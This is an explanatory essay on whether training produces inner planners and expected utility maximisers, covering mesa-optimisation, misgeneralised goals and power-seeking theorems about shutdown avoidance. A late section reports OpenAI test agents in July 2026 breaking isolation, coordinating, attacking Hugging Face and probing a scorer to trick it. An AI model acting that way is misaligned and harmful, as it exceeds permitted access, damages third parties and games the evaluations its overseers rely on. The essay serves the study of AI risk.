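DragonGod describes search as keeping whatever computations raised scores in the past, and planning could be one of them. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, gave the best-known argument for expecting search to find planning when tasks are varied. They call a system an optimiser if it searches possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but is not an optimiser, because its designer, not the cap, compared the options. Gradient descent is an optimiser, and the network it produces may be one too, in which case they call the network a mesa-optimiser, from a Greek word for "below". "Inner planner" is a plainer name for much the same thing.

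Hubinger and colleagues worried that a network could become a powerful planner without its developers intending it, and that it could plan for something other than the measure they trained it on. They expected this mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019, so their argument is theoretical.

### Why varied tasks favour planners

Tic-tac-toe needs no planner, since a few simple rules give perfect play. Hubinger and colleagues use a toy model to show why harder and more varied tasks might. Training has a fixed amount of optimisation to spend, P, which they measure in bits. Each bit halves the set of behaviours still under consideration. Training can spend its bits on tuning responses to each of N situations, or on building a planner that does x bits of optimisation itself in whatever situation it meets. If such a planner costs f(x) bits to build, each situation gets a total of

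(P − f(x))/N + x.

The tuning has to be divided among all N situations, but the planner works on one situation at a time and can use all its effort there. Under the model's assumptions, training arrives at the x that maximises the total. Suppose P is 10,000 and f(x) is x².

| Situations (N) | Best planner strength (x) | Bits per situation with that planner | Bits per situation without a planner |
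|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 5,000.5 | 5,000 |
| 100 | 50 | 125 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 10 |

With two situations the planner is hardly worth building. With 1,000, training does best to spend everything on it.

The model favours the planner by assuming that every situation needs completely different behaviour. In the earlier choice between two actions, the single rule "action 1 whenever the chance is above 40%" replaced a hundred table entries. If ten rules of this kind cover the 1,000 situations, N is effectively ten, and the best planner raises the total only from 1,000 bits to 1,002.5. The planner's advantage therefore depends less on the number of situations than on whether simple rules cover them.

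Gradient descent also has to be able to reach a planner. It moves in small steps that each improve the score, at least roughly, and a partly formed planner may be useless. A network that predicts the results of its actions but can't yet compare those results gains nothing from the predictions. Hubinger and colleagues accept that training might therefore miss a planner that would have scored very well. They think larger networks make one easier to find.

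### The compression argument

They also argue that a planner is a short way of writing down a long list of good responses. Suppose a network has to get through 10,000 different mazes, and the route through each is 50 moves long. Each move is up, down, left or right, which takes 2 bits to record, so each route takes 100 bits and the whole list takes 1,000,000 bits.

A program that solves mazes is much shorter. It can write 0 on the starting square, 1 on every open square next to it, 2 on every open square next to those, and so on until it reaches the exit. It then follows the numbers back down to the start. A programmer could write this in about 400 characters, or 3,200 bits. The list reaches that length at 32 mazes, and the program also solves mazes outside the training set. Hubinger and colleagues point out that one long maze could be enough. At 2 bits a move, any route of more than 1,600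 moves takes more space than the program.

This matters only if training favours short descriptions. Wentworth argues in *What's General-Purpose Search?* (2022) that it does. If a solution needs only some of a network's weights, the others can take almost any value. Many settings of the weights therefore give the same solution, which makes training more likely to find it.

Ivan Vendrov disagreed that month in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022). He suspects that people expect short programs because human programmers like them. Programmers' time costs more than computers' time, so they write code that is short and easy to follow even if it runs slowly. Taken to the extreme, this preference is absurd, because the shortest sorting program is probably one that shuffles the list at random until it is in order, which takes more than three million shuffles on average for ten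 different numbers. Gradient descent works with a fixed amount of computation, and Vendrov thinks it favours networks whose weights are small overall. Such networks need not have short descriptions, since there is no short way to write down a billion small random weights.

Vendrov also argued in the comments on Wentworth's post that if trained networks had short descriptions, engineers should be able to shrink GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights, by a factor of 10 to 100. In practice, he said, they manage a factor of about 2 before performance drops sharply. Another commenter, Lucius Bushnaq, replied that a factor of 2 is already a lot of freedom, and that the freedom might also lie in combinations of weights, in which case engineers could not remove any single weight. Bushnaq had some tentative mathematical evidence that small weights and short descriptions go together after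 all, and Vendrov said a proof would change his mind. The compression argument therefore depends on an unsettled question about how networks learn.

### The cost of planning at every decision

Planning also takes time whenever the network acts, while a stored response only has to be looked up. Vendrov describes a typical network as having at most 50 steps that must run one after another, with about 100 million multiplications and additions in each. The maze program can number many squares at the same time, but it must write the 1s before the 2s. A 50-move route would therefore use up all 50 steps before the network began to trace its way back. Looking up a stored route would take far fewer steps. The list of routes would also fit easily in a large network's memory, because a million bits is only 125 kilobytes.

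Hubinger and colleagues anticipated much of this. They noted that developers use far more computation to train a model than to run it, which makes it more efficient to do the optimisation during training. They also guessed that the smallest possible circuit for a task would never be a mesa-optimiser.

Vendrov makes an exception for randomly generated mazes, where no stored route helps, and thinks training could well produce a planner there. His argument also covers only systems that evaluate many candidates before choosing one. A system could instead steer towards a goal as a thermostat does, by measuring the gap between the current state and the target and correcting it. He gives the example of AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game StarCraft very well and, he thinks, probably doesn't compare many possibilities before each action. Goal-directed behaviour could therefore appear without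 the kind of planning that he thinks takes too much computation.

The limit of 50 steps has also become less important since 2022. Developers now train language models to write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. The network runs again for each fragment of text and can use everything it has already written, so an answer can take many thousands of steps. The limit still applies to planning within a single run, but a model can continue a plan across runs by writing it out.

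### A planner that accepts any goal

Wentworth thinks Vendrov and others have too narrow an idea of planning. They picture a system that lists complete plans and rejects the bad ones, which would be too slow to be practical. A person planning a trip to the grocery store instead deals with one constraint at a time and ignores the rest. Her time is scarce, so she first looks for a gap in her calendar, and only then picks a shop near wherever she will be. She remembers that frozen food has to go straight home, which rules out some of the gaps. Computer scientists call this technique relaxation, and it works for many problems.

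Wentworth emphasises that one planner can accept many different goals. To find a route from Los Angeles to Seattle, a program can first look for routes from Los Angeles to San Francisco or Sacramento, using the same method with a different destination. If a task has 1,000 kinds of subproblem and each needs its own planner of 3,200 bits, the planners take 3.2 million bits in total. A single planner that accepts any of the 1,000 as input needs 3,200 bits, plus about 10 more each time to specify which one. If training favours compact solutions, it should favour the shared planner. Wentworth adds that shortcuts for planning depend more on the environment than on the goal. For example, someone with little free time does well to start with her calendar whether she is planning a holiday or a dentist's appointment.

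Vendrov said this had moved him "substantially" towards expecting inner planners, but he objected that a network can only reuse one planner on subproblems if it can run the same part of itself repeatedly. Transformers, the networks behind most language models, pass information through their layers once for each fragment of text, so they would need a separate copy of the planner at each depth. Written reasoning weakens this objection too, since it lets the model reuse the same layers as often as needed.

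Another commenter, Thane Ruthenis, gave a reason that doesn't depend on compression. Agents in the real world keep facing problems they have never met, and some failures are fatal. A list of stored responses doesn't help with such problems, however much memory the agent has.

The two sides also use the word "search" differently. Vendrov means evaluating many candidates, while Wentworth means any method that accepts a wide range of problems and returns good plans. A person who weighs up a few dozen options with the help of analogies is hardly searching in Vendrov's sense, but is a prime example of search in Wentworth's. *Searching for Search*, a later post, says that "we don't even know what 'search' is". Much of the dispute disappears if the question is only whether a trained system could plan for goals it had not met before.

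Wentworth hopes researchers could find such a planner inside a network, along with the network's own concept of what people want, and set that concept as the planner's goal. He calls this retargeting the search. It would avoid the danger of a planner with the wrong goal, although people would still have to choose the right one.

Critics doubted that the goal could be separated so cleanly from the rest of the planner. A system that can perform 10¹⁵ operations can't consider 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It might consider ten, or a million, and most of the skill would lie in coming up with good ones. The chess program Stockfish, for example, relies on specialised knowledge about which positions lead to a win. Much of that knowledge would be useless if its goal were to keep as many pawns as possible. Wentworth replied that general methods can produce new shortcuts for new goals. But if the critics are right,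 a network trained mainly for one purpose might plan well only for that purpose.

### The limits of imitation

A commenter replying to DragonGod's post of December 2022 thought language models could do useful things because people had worked out how to do them and written the results down. Imitation, with some training on human ratings, might produce a system as good at each task as the best person at that task. No single human is that good at everything, but the commenter argued that a system could go far beyond what people already know how to do only if it chose actions for their consequences.

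DragonGod replied that language models are products of selection and do not simply borrow human abilities, and that strong enough selection for predicting a large and varied body of text should lead to general intelligence, which could in principle go far beyond the human level. Predicting a text can be harder than writing it. For example, an author can multiply two large prime numbers and write down the product followed by the primes. To predict the primes, a model has to factorise the product, which is much harder than multiplying them. This shows that the difficulty of the training task isn't capped at the human level, but not that gradient descent would find a way to do the harder parts.

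Another reader pointed out that models trained on protein sequences learn to predict proteins without imitating any person. The commenter answered that natural selection had in effect chosen the proteins for their consequences. This answer supports only a weaker version of the argument. Consequences still have to be compared somewhere, but that could happen during natural selection or training, and the finished system could then run on stored responses. AlphaStar may be an example.

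A system therefore needs an inner planner to go far beyond human ability only where training can't compare the options in advance. Inventing a new technology may be such a case, since nobody can reward a system thousands of times for inventing the same thing. Imitation might also lead to planning. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that a system which predicts people may have to reproduce something like human planning, and could then use the same machinery for itself.

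The best game-playing programs show what planning can add, but they are awkward evidence for this view. Hubinger and colleagues note that the leading chess and Go programs combined learned judgement with a planning procedure that engineers had written by hand, so training did not have to discover one. They suggest that building in a planner may even reduce the pressure on the network to develop its own.

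### Why an inner planner might have the wrong goal

Turner's point that agents with different aims can earn the same reward also applies to inner planners. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a room where pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and nothing else turns it on. A planner whose goal is light and a planner whose goal is pressing buttons will both press the button as often as they can. If the developers reward light, both planners earn the maximum reward.

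The wrong goal may also be easier to use. If people cared only about spreading their genes, a child would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly reduces its chances of having children twenty years later. Disliking pain is much quicker. Similarly, a cleaning robot might learn the goal of collecting dust in its vacuum cleaner, because dust is simpler to measure than the cleanliness of a house. It would clean well in training, but in someone's home it might vacuum up the soil from a potted plant because that gives it more dust.

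Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Nate Soares, its president, base a popular version of this worry on the absence of design. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), their book argues that people will, by default, lose control of superhuman AI if they build it. They say developers grow AI systems rather than craft them. The book's online *Resources for Chapter 2* contrast these systems with traditional handmade software and say that AI breaks many common assumptions about human inventions.

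They next argue that training for success produces wants. The *Resources for Chapter 3* define wanting by behaviour, so an AI wants something if it reliably steers the world towards certain outcomes, anticipates obstacles and adapts when circumstances change, whether or not it has feelings. *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?* argues that curing ageing would probably take a dogged and strategic system, so companies that want such results will make their systems more driven, whether or not they mean to. The authors see early signs of this in OpenAI's o1 model, whose persistence in a computer security exercise came from training on general puzzles rather than on hacking.

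Nobody chooses what these systems end up wanting. If people train an AI to paint barns red, it may come to like bright colours, approving looks, or several such things at once. *Why would an AI steer toward anything other than what it was trained to steer toward?* predicts "a whole plethora of preferences". DragonGod could accept almost all of this, because both sides think that search produces a mixture of values. The mixture alarms Yudkowsky and Soares because a clever system could pursue those values in ways its developers never saw in training.

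Pope, one of the founders of shard theory, objects that developers have far more control over training than natural selection had over people. He argues in *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* that natural selection could not act against a taste for ice cream because there was none in the ancestral environment, whereas developers can penalise an AI directly when it does something they dislike. This reply is good when the unwanted behaviour shows up in training. It is weaker for the robot that first meets a potted plant in somebody's home, unless the developers anticipated potted plants or can retrain the robot before it does much harm.

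A system might also work tenaciously on each puzzle it receives but have no aim that carries over to the next one. It would meet the definition of wanting during every puzzle but have no reason to seek power between them. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument therefore also requires that the system's drives last beyond the task. Lawfare's review of the book calls its central thesis unproven, partly because nobody knows how hard it is to give an AI the goals its developers intend. Unfamiliar motives might also be safe enough, a possibility that *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* considers in reply to the book.

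### From a planner to a fixed utility function

Even a system with a powerful inner planner might not have strong coherence. Hubinger and colleagues assume that an inner planner will have a coherent objective, but concede in a footnote that planning may not be sufficient for one. The goal of Wentworth's planner is an input that changes from one subproblem to the next, so whether the whole system maximises one fixed utility function depends on what supplies the top-level goals. When a critic asked what the goal of such a system would be, Wentworth said that retargeting should apply only to the outermost use of the planner. He thinks people have such a planner, but that most rarely use it and are unsure what goal to give it.

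One way to close the gap is to extend the compression argument to goals. In a passage that Vendrov quotes, Wentworth says we can probably rule out a collection of situation-dependent computations, because a planner with a simple objective would be much more compact. This directly challenges shard theory, but it leaves out a third possibility, a planner with different goals in different situations. Merging the household robot's two goals saves very little compared with replacing a million bits of stored routes with a 3,200-bit planner. If tidiness in the kitchen and quiet in the nursery each take 100 bits to describe, a single utility function that rewards both still has to describe both.

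Compression favours a single goal much more clearly when training uses the same measure of success throughout. Training rewards a chess network for winning, whatever the position, so if the network develops an inner planner, that planner may well have one fixed goal. Developers train general assistants on a huge range of tasks with different measures of success. This variety favours planning, according to Hubinger's model, but it also gives the planner many different things to plan for, unless something common to all the tasks, such as a high score, becomes the goal.

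## The view that the risk does not depend on expected utility

On a third view, it matters much less whether search produces expected utility maximisers, because some maximisers are harmless and some other systems are dangerous. DragonGod holds this view as well as the conjecture about design. In the December 2022 post, DragonGod says that the case for existential risk from AI never needed expected utility maximisers. DragonGod also thinks that talking about them may do harm, since people who notice that an argument for a danger is bad may take the danger less seriously.

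### Maximisers that leave the world alone

A common argument that useful AI will lead to catastrophe has two steps. The first is the exploitation argument, whose conclusion is that a useful AI will maximise some utility function. The second is that utility maximisers are dangerous, because they accept no rules about how they get results, care about the whole future and always have a use for more resources. Even a machine that cared only about keeping one house safe would seek more power, because that would make the house slightly more likely to stay safe.

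One writer on LessWrong rejects the second step. Utility can depend on an agent's actions as well as on the state of the world. Suppose a trading program, A, cares only about profit. A second program could have this utility function:

- If A's choice would be legal, U = 1 for copying A and 0 for anything else.
- If A's choice would be illegal, U = 1 for making no trades and 0 for anything else.

The second program maximises its utility and makes the same trades as A whenever they are legal, but it never breaks the law for profit. Shah's function for the twitching robot also gives points for actions, but nobody could write it without first knowing everything the robot does. A programmer could write the second program's function in advance and use it to predict what the program will do. But the program's safety depends on how complete the law is. If A found a way to ruin a pension fund through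 legal trades, the second program would make the same trades.

A maximiser can also be harmless because it has few options. A chess program may have a fixed utility function over positions and pursue it with superhuman skill, which comes close to strong coherence within the game. But it will never hack its opponent's computer, because it can choose only legal moves. The modesty of its goal has little to do with its safety. If a system that understood the wider world and could act in it had the same goal, the argument about the house would apply.

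"Search, Design and Expected Utility" concedes that goals about outcomes alone may be easier to train. For example, a trading firm learns its profit every day, but courts take much longer to decide whether a trade was legal. Developers could first train an agent with such goals, then train a second agent to imitate it except where it breaks a rule. This might roughly double the cost of training. But the approach fails if the first agent is capable enough to do serious harm before anyone can copy it, and a rule such as "don't fool us" is hard to enforce on a system that is good at fooling people.

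The training method MONA is a step in this direction. It rewards an agent for the immediate result of each action and for an overseer's opinion of that action, but not for later results. The writer expects the leading companies to want constrained agents anyway, since an agent that ignores rules makes a poor product. But a company that believed it was racing to build superintelligence might decide differently.

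### Danger without maximisation

DragonGod's own worries were about AI systems that seek power without maximising a utility function. People pursue goals and seek power this way, so AI systems could too. Systems that seek power may be more useful to their owners and better at spreading themselves, and if so, competition would favour them. If many such systems competed, people could gradually lose control of their future without any one system having planned it. DragonGod thought this more pressing than extinction, which DragonGod did not expect in the near term.

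Turner, the co-founder of shard theory, has tried to prove part of this. In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), he and four colleagues, including Shah, defined power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. They showed that in many environments where an agent can shut down, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open. The proof covered only agents that maximise reward perfectly, but *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) removed that restriction.

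A small case shows how the proof works. An AI can accept shutdown, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and bring about any one of three others. Its goal assigns the four outcomes utilities of 3, 2, 1 and 0 in some order, so there are 24 possible goals. Shutdown has the highest utility in six of them. Swapping shutdown's utility with that of any other outcome turns each of these six into a goal that favours staying on. Each of the six allows three such swaps, and no two swaps produce the same goal, so 18 goals favour staying on. If all 24 goals are equally likely, the AI has a three in four chance of staying on.

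Turner and Tadepalli call a way of making decisions retargetable if changing the goal in this way changes the choice. Suppose each of n swaps turns every goal that leads to shutdown into one that leads to staying on, and the new goals are all different. Then at least n times as many goals lead to staying on as to shutdown.

This argument does not require the agent to maximise. The table adds two other agents to the small case. One favours better outcomes but does not always choose the best. It chooses each outcome with a probability proportional to e^u, where u is the outcome's utility. The other picks at random among all outcomes with a utility of at least 2.

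| Utility of shutdown | Maximiser's chance of staying on | Chance if the agent leans towards better outcomes | Chance if the agent picks anything good enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0% | 36% | 50% |
| 2 | 100% | 76% | 50% |
| 1 | 100% | 91% | 100% |
| 0 | 100% | 97% | 100% |

Each agent stays on 75% of the time on average. The agent that leans towards better outcomes will probably stay on for three out of four goals, just like the maximiser. Even an agent that tried to bring about the worst outcome would do so too.

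The theorem covers so many agents because it mostly counts outcomes. An agent that ignored its goal and picked one of the four outcomes at random would also stay on 75% of the time. Every goal would also have to be equally likely for the count to give the probability that a real system stays on, and developers do not choose goals at random. Turner and Tadepalli accept that their results don't prove anyone will build an AI that seeks power. The theorem does not apply, for instance, to a system that accepts shutdown whatever its goal.

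It also gives little reason to fear agents that value actions for their own sake. Turner and Tadepalli discuss the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. Suppose the player has five possible first moves and will die unless it climbs down the ladder. An agent that cares about where it ends up will climb down under most goals, because most outcomes require it to be alive, whereas one that cares only about which move it makes will climb down under just one goal in five and die under the rest. Turner and Tadepalli find such agents less worrying but less useful. The trading program, which values actions but copies a profitable trader, suggests that they need not be much less useful.

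The two researchers also speculate that better training methods make agents more retargetable. DQN, an older learning algorithm, never gets out of the first room of *Montezuma's Revenge*, so changing its reward cannot send it to another room. An algorithm that explores well can learn to reach many rooms, and developers can direct it to any of them by changing the reward. In 2022 they thought the only reason AI agents were not dangerous in this way was that they could not yet learn such complicated behaviour.

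### Goals that training leaves open

The theorem treats all rearrangements of a goal alike, but training rules many of them out. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, try to account for this by assuming that an agent's goal is drawn at random from all those that fit its training. In the game CoinRun, for example, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so wanting the coin and wanting to reach the end both fit. In their model, the trained agent then faces a new situation in which it can accept or avoid shutdown.

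Training has not determined how much the agent values anything in the new situation, so the swapping argument also applies there. The agent can be shut down only once, but it can return to some other states repeatedly. Suppose its goal gives 5 points for shutdown and 2 for each visit to a certain room, and that all the visits it could make are together worth two immediate ones after allowing for delay. Shutdown is then worth 5 points and the room 4. If we swap the two values, shutdown is worth 2 points and the room 10. With n such rooms, at least n/(n + 1) of the goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown, so the share is at least 90% for nine rooms.

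This result depends on strong assumptions, most of which Krakovna and Kramar list as questions for future work. The agent must have learned a goal and must weight later rewards almost as heavily as immediate ones. It must also be unable to return from the new situation to any state it visited in training, and shutdown must be new to it. Developers could break this last condition by shutting the agent down often during training and rewarding it for not resisting. The proof would then no longer apply, although the agent might still resist shutdown later.

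### How much random goals can predict

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow examines the philosopher Nick Bostrom's broader claim that a superintelligent AI would probably pursue survival, resources and technology whatever it wanted, because they help with so many goals. Gallow replies that something can be worth having without being worth pursuing. A billion dollars would help most people get what they want, but few try to become billionaires, because trying would take too much time and probably fail. Likewise, an AI whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to stockpile resources first.

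Gallow also thinks an outcome should include how the agent got there. An AI that wants to calculate digits of pi might prefer not to interrupt its calculations to overpower humanity, even if it could calculate faster afterwards. Gallow assumes the AI's desires are random over these complete outcomes. So when it has two options and no later choices to make, it is equally likely to prefer either.

Gallow does find three biases. The AI is somewhat more likely to choose actions that leave less to chance, it tends to prefer options that lead to more choices later, and in many decisions it is more likely to keep its present desires than to change them. However, Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a co-author deny in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals.

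This last bias fits the small case above, where staying on leads to a further choice among three outcomes. But having more choices is different from surviving. Gallow imagines an AI that can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if it survives. If there are at most five rounds, the AI can plan to play any number from zero to five, so five of its six plans start with Russian roulette. If it is equally likely to adopt any of them, it will probably play.

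Gallow therefore calls Bostrom's thesis "mostly false" and thinks we need evidence about what AI systems will want. The argument is a good reply to anyone who infers catastrophe from random goals alone. It does much less to show that AI systems are safe, because training does not produce random goals, and some of the goals it produces may give an AI strong reasons to resist shutdown.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends a limited version of Bostrom's claim. Power is useful for most goals, but often we can't tell which option gives more of it without knowing the goal. For example, whether a key to a laboratory or a key to a bank gives more power depends on what the holder wants, but a master key that opens every door is at least as good as either. Tarsney concludes that we can predict more about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power than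 about other agents. The danger therefore depends heavily on an AI's opportunities as well as its goal. But Tarsney assumes an expected utility maximiser throughout, so the result does not automatically extend to agents that don't maximise expected utility.

Even an AI that wants power may not want it enough to destroy everyone else. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare AI systems to countries, which can seek power without wiping out all their rivals, partly because a country may care a little about people elsewhere.

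### OpenAI's agents in July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI tested the hacking skills of many AI agents. Some of the tasks were impossible because of mistakes in the test. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from each other, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two employees of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research.

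Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. If the agents understood the scorer, they could try to trick it into passing them. Greenblatt (2026) adds in a summary with the same title that the agents only rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people.

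These findings support the third view. The agents broke into another company's systems to get better marks in a test. They sought information and access because these would help them pass, and nothing in the findings suggests that they wanted power for its own sake. An agent that pursues a goal hard enough can do this without having one fixed utility function.

The agents were persistent. They worked on the problem for days, divided up the work and tried several approaches. That fits Yudkowsky and Soares's definition of wanting. OpenAI's name for the main model was "highly-persistent internal model".

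There is much less evidence that the agents had a fixed utility function. Some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others, and some deliberately ended their own runs. An agent that cared only about its own score would not have done this, and neither would one that cared above all about staying on. Their behaviour might fit maximising the group's success, but any behaviour fits some utility function. The agents also did not all behave alike. One refused to take part because it judged the plan malicious, and a commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, the LessWrong version of the report, wanted to honour it.

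The investigation covered one kind of test over about a week, so it cannot show whether the agents' aim would have carried over to other tasks. To find a fixed utility function, researchers would have to check whether the same model makes the same trade-offs in unrelated situations.

The finding about motive is also tentative. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI tools that they describe as often unreliable. Much of their evidence was the agents' written reasoning, and Turner pointed out that such reasoning may not show why a model acted as it did.

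The investigators did not examine how training had produced the behaviour. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants independent investigators to check whether particular training runs reinforced it. Their findings would be evidence about the agents' goals, because training could have made the agents persistent at each task separately or given them a single aim that lasts from one task to the next.

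## Can a capable expected utility maximiser be designed?

DragonGod's conjecture includes the engineering claim that nobody knows how to design a capable optimiser for a rich environment. This claim is easier to check than most of the debate, because people have been trying to design one for decades. One of them has defined an ideal expected utility maximiser, but no computer can run it. Others have built programs that beat the best humans at chess and Go, and these programs contain a hand-written maximising procedure.

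### AIXI

Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist, defined the ideal maximiser around 2000 and named it AIXI. It starts out knowing nothing about its world. At each step it takes an action and receives an observation and a reward, and its goal is to collect as much reward as possible. Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009), in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, give its rule for choosing the action at time t:

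aₜ = arg max(aₜ) Σ(oₜrₜ) … max(aₜ₊ₘ) Σ(oₜ₊ₘrₜ₊ₘ) [rₜ + … + rₜ₊ₘ] · Σ(q) 2^(−ℓ(q))

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The last sum runs over every computer program q that outputs exactly this sequence of observations and rewards when given AIXI's actions as input. Each of these programs is a theory of how the world works. ℓ(q) is the program's length in bits, and each extra bit halves the program's weight. The square brackets contain the total reward in one possible future, from now until m steps ahead. The sums over observations (o) and rewards (r) average over what the world might do, and each "max" picks the best action at that point. "Arg max" means the action with the highest total.

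Suppose only two programs fit everything AIXI has seen so far. One is 10 bits long and predicts a reward of 1 for pressing the left lever and 0 for the right. The other is 12 bits long and predicts 0 for the left lever and 5 for the right. Their weights are 1/1,024 and 1/4,096, which amount to probabilities of 80% and 20%. If AIXI looks just one step ahead, the left lever has an expected reward of 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 and the right lever 0.2 × 5 = 1, so AIXI presses the right lever. If it gets no reward, the 12-bit program no longer fits, and AIXI presses the left lever from then on.

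Veness and colleagues include a proof that AIXI's predictions become accurate. It bounds the expected sum, over all time steps, of the squared difference between the probability AIXI gives to what happens next and the true probability. If the shortest program for the real world is K bits long, this sum is at most K·ln 2, or about 693 for a 1,000-bit program. AIXI therefore can't keep making large errors forever. The bound only covers what follows from actions AIXI takes, so its predictions about actions it never tries could stay wrong.

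AIXI is an excellent design by Flint's standard, since each part has a short and true description. It has a fixed goal, but nobody has to describe that goal in terms of the world, because AIXI adds up the rewards it receives. Someone still has to arrange for the rewards to arrive when the right things happen.

No computer can run AIXI, because it would have to check infinitely many programs. Some of them run forever without producing the next output, and no general method can identify all of these in advance. If a computer ran more and more programs for longer and longer, its probability estimates would approach the true values, but no one could tell how close they were. *A Monte Carlo Algorithm for Universally Optimal Bayesian Sequence Prediction and Planning* (2010) quotes Hutter's view that AIXI is intractable but can serve as a "gold standard" for research on general AI.

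Hutter also defined a version that considers only programs below a certain length and running time. A computer could run this version in principle, but it would have to try every such program at every step. There are more than 10³⁰ programs shorter than 100 bits, and the maze-solving program described earlier takes 3,200 bits.

Even an agent that knew exactly how its world worked would need a lot of computation to evaluate the rest of the formula. With 10 possible actions and 10 possible observations at each step, every step multiplies the number of possible futures by 100. Looking 10 steps ahead means considering 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰, futures. A computer that checked a billion futures a second would need about 3,000 years to choose one action.

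Planning is much easier in some worlds. If a world has only 1,000 distinct states, many branches pass through the same states, so a planner can store one value for each state and reuse it. Planning ten steps ahead then takes about a million calculations. In rich environments, states seldom repeat this much, so a planner has to ignore almost all of the branches, which requires some idea of which ones matter.

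### A working approximation

Veness and colleagues replaced both computationally demanding parts of AIXI. Their agent uses Monte Carlo tree search to sample a few hundred or a few thousand possible futures, giving more samples to the actions that have looked best so far. This is a form of planning, despite the word "search" in its name, because it looks through possible moves and not possible programs. In place of all possible programs, the agent uses a family of simple models that predict the next piece of data from the most recent data, at most 96 bits in these experiments.

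The agent came close to optimal play on eight small problems, including a few mazes, noughts and crosses against an opponent that moved at random, rock-paper-scissors against a slightly predictable opponent, and a version of poker with three cards. It started each one without knowing the rules. Learning noughts and crosses took 500,000 steps of experience, and each move then took about four seconds of planning. Learning the poker game took five million steps.

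The hardest test was a version of the arcade game Pac-Man in which the agent could see only its immediate surroundings. Planning would have been difficult even for an agent that fully knew the rules, because the game has about 10⁶⁰ possible states. The agent learned not to run into walls, to look for food and to run away from ghosts. It did not learn to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill, which lets it eat them. Veness and colleagues thought it unrealistic to expect the agent to cope with real images or sound.

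Veness and colleagues also replaced the tree search with a much cruder planner, which tried each action once and then simulated random moves. This made little or no difference on seven of the eight small problems. On the eighth, where the agent has to listen for a tiger while sitting down, then stand up and open a door, the average reward fell from 3.97 to −0.97. They suspect that most of the problems depended less on planning several steps ahead than on learning an accurate model. *A Direct Approximation of AIXI Using Logical State Abstractions* (2022) therefore left the planning unchanged and improved the model by making it easier for people to add background knowledge.

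### Deep Blue, AlphaZero and MuZero

Three game-playing programs show the same division between planning and knowledge on a much larger scale. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997. The AI company DeepMind introduced AlphaZero in 2017 and MuZero in 2019. Each program has a way to work out what position a move leads to, a way to evaluate that position, and a planning loop that considers possible moves and replies.

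| | Deep Blue | AlphaZero | MuZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning loop | Written | Written | Written |
| Rules or world model | Written | Written | Learned |
| Evaluation of positions | Written | Learned | Learned |

Deep Blue's planning loop assumed that the opponent would always make the best reply, and skipped moves that it could prove were no better than one it had already found. Hot Chips conference slides about its hardware describe 480 special chips that together examined 200 million positions a second. Its designers set out to include every rule for evaluating positions that they could find in chess books, and added others for the known weaknesses of computers. Almost all of Deep Blue was therefore designed, and it was the best chess player in the world. It depended on centuries of human writing about chess, and nothing in it helped with any other game.

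AlphaZero kept a hand-written planning loop and hand-written rules, but learned to evaluate positions by playing against itself. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes a neural network that takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and a number v. The game's result, z, is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Training reduces the squared error (z − v)², which pushes v towards the average result from similar positions. If the program wins 60% of games from such positions, draws 30% and loses 10%, the best v is 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5.

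The planning loop is another version of Monte Carlo tree search. It simulates many continuations, favouring moves to which the network assigns a high probability, that have led to high values and that it has not tried often. The program usually plays the move it has explored most. During training, the network also learns to predict which moves the loop will favour, so the loop can start from better predictions.

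AlphaZero overtook the chess program Stockfish after four hours of training, with 5,000 specialised processors generating its games. In a 100-game match, it won 28, drew 72 and lost none. It examined about 80,000 positions a second against Stockfish's 70 million, but its learned judgement made up for the difference. The same algorithm also mastered Go and shogi (Japanese chess), but DeepMind trained a separate network for each game. *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained for chess can't play Go well.

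MuZero also learned the world model. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes three trained networks. The first turns the current position into a list of numbers, the second predicts how those numbers change after a move and what reward the move brings, and the third predicts the value and the likely moves. The planning loop works entirely on these numbers. MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it at Go, without being given the rules. It also set a record on 57 Atari games, with a median score about 20 times that of a human tester.

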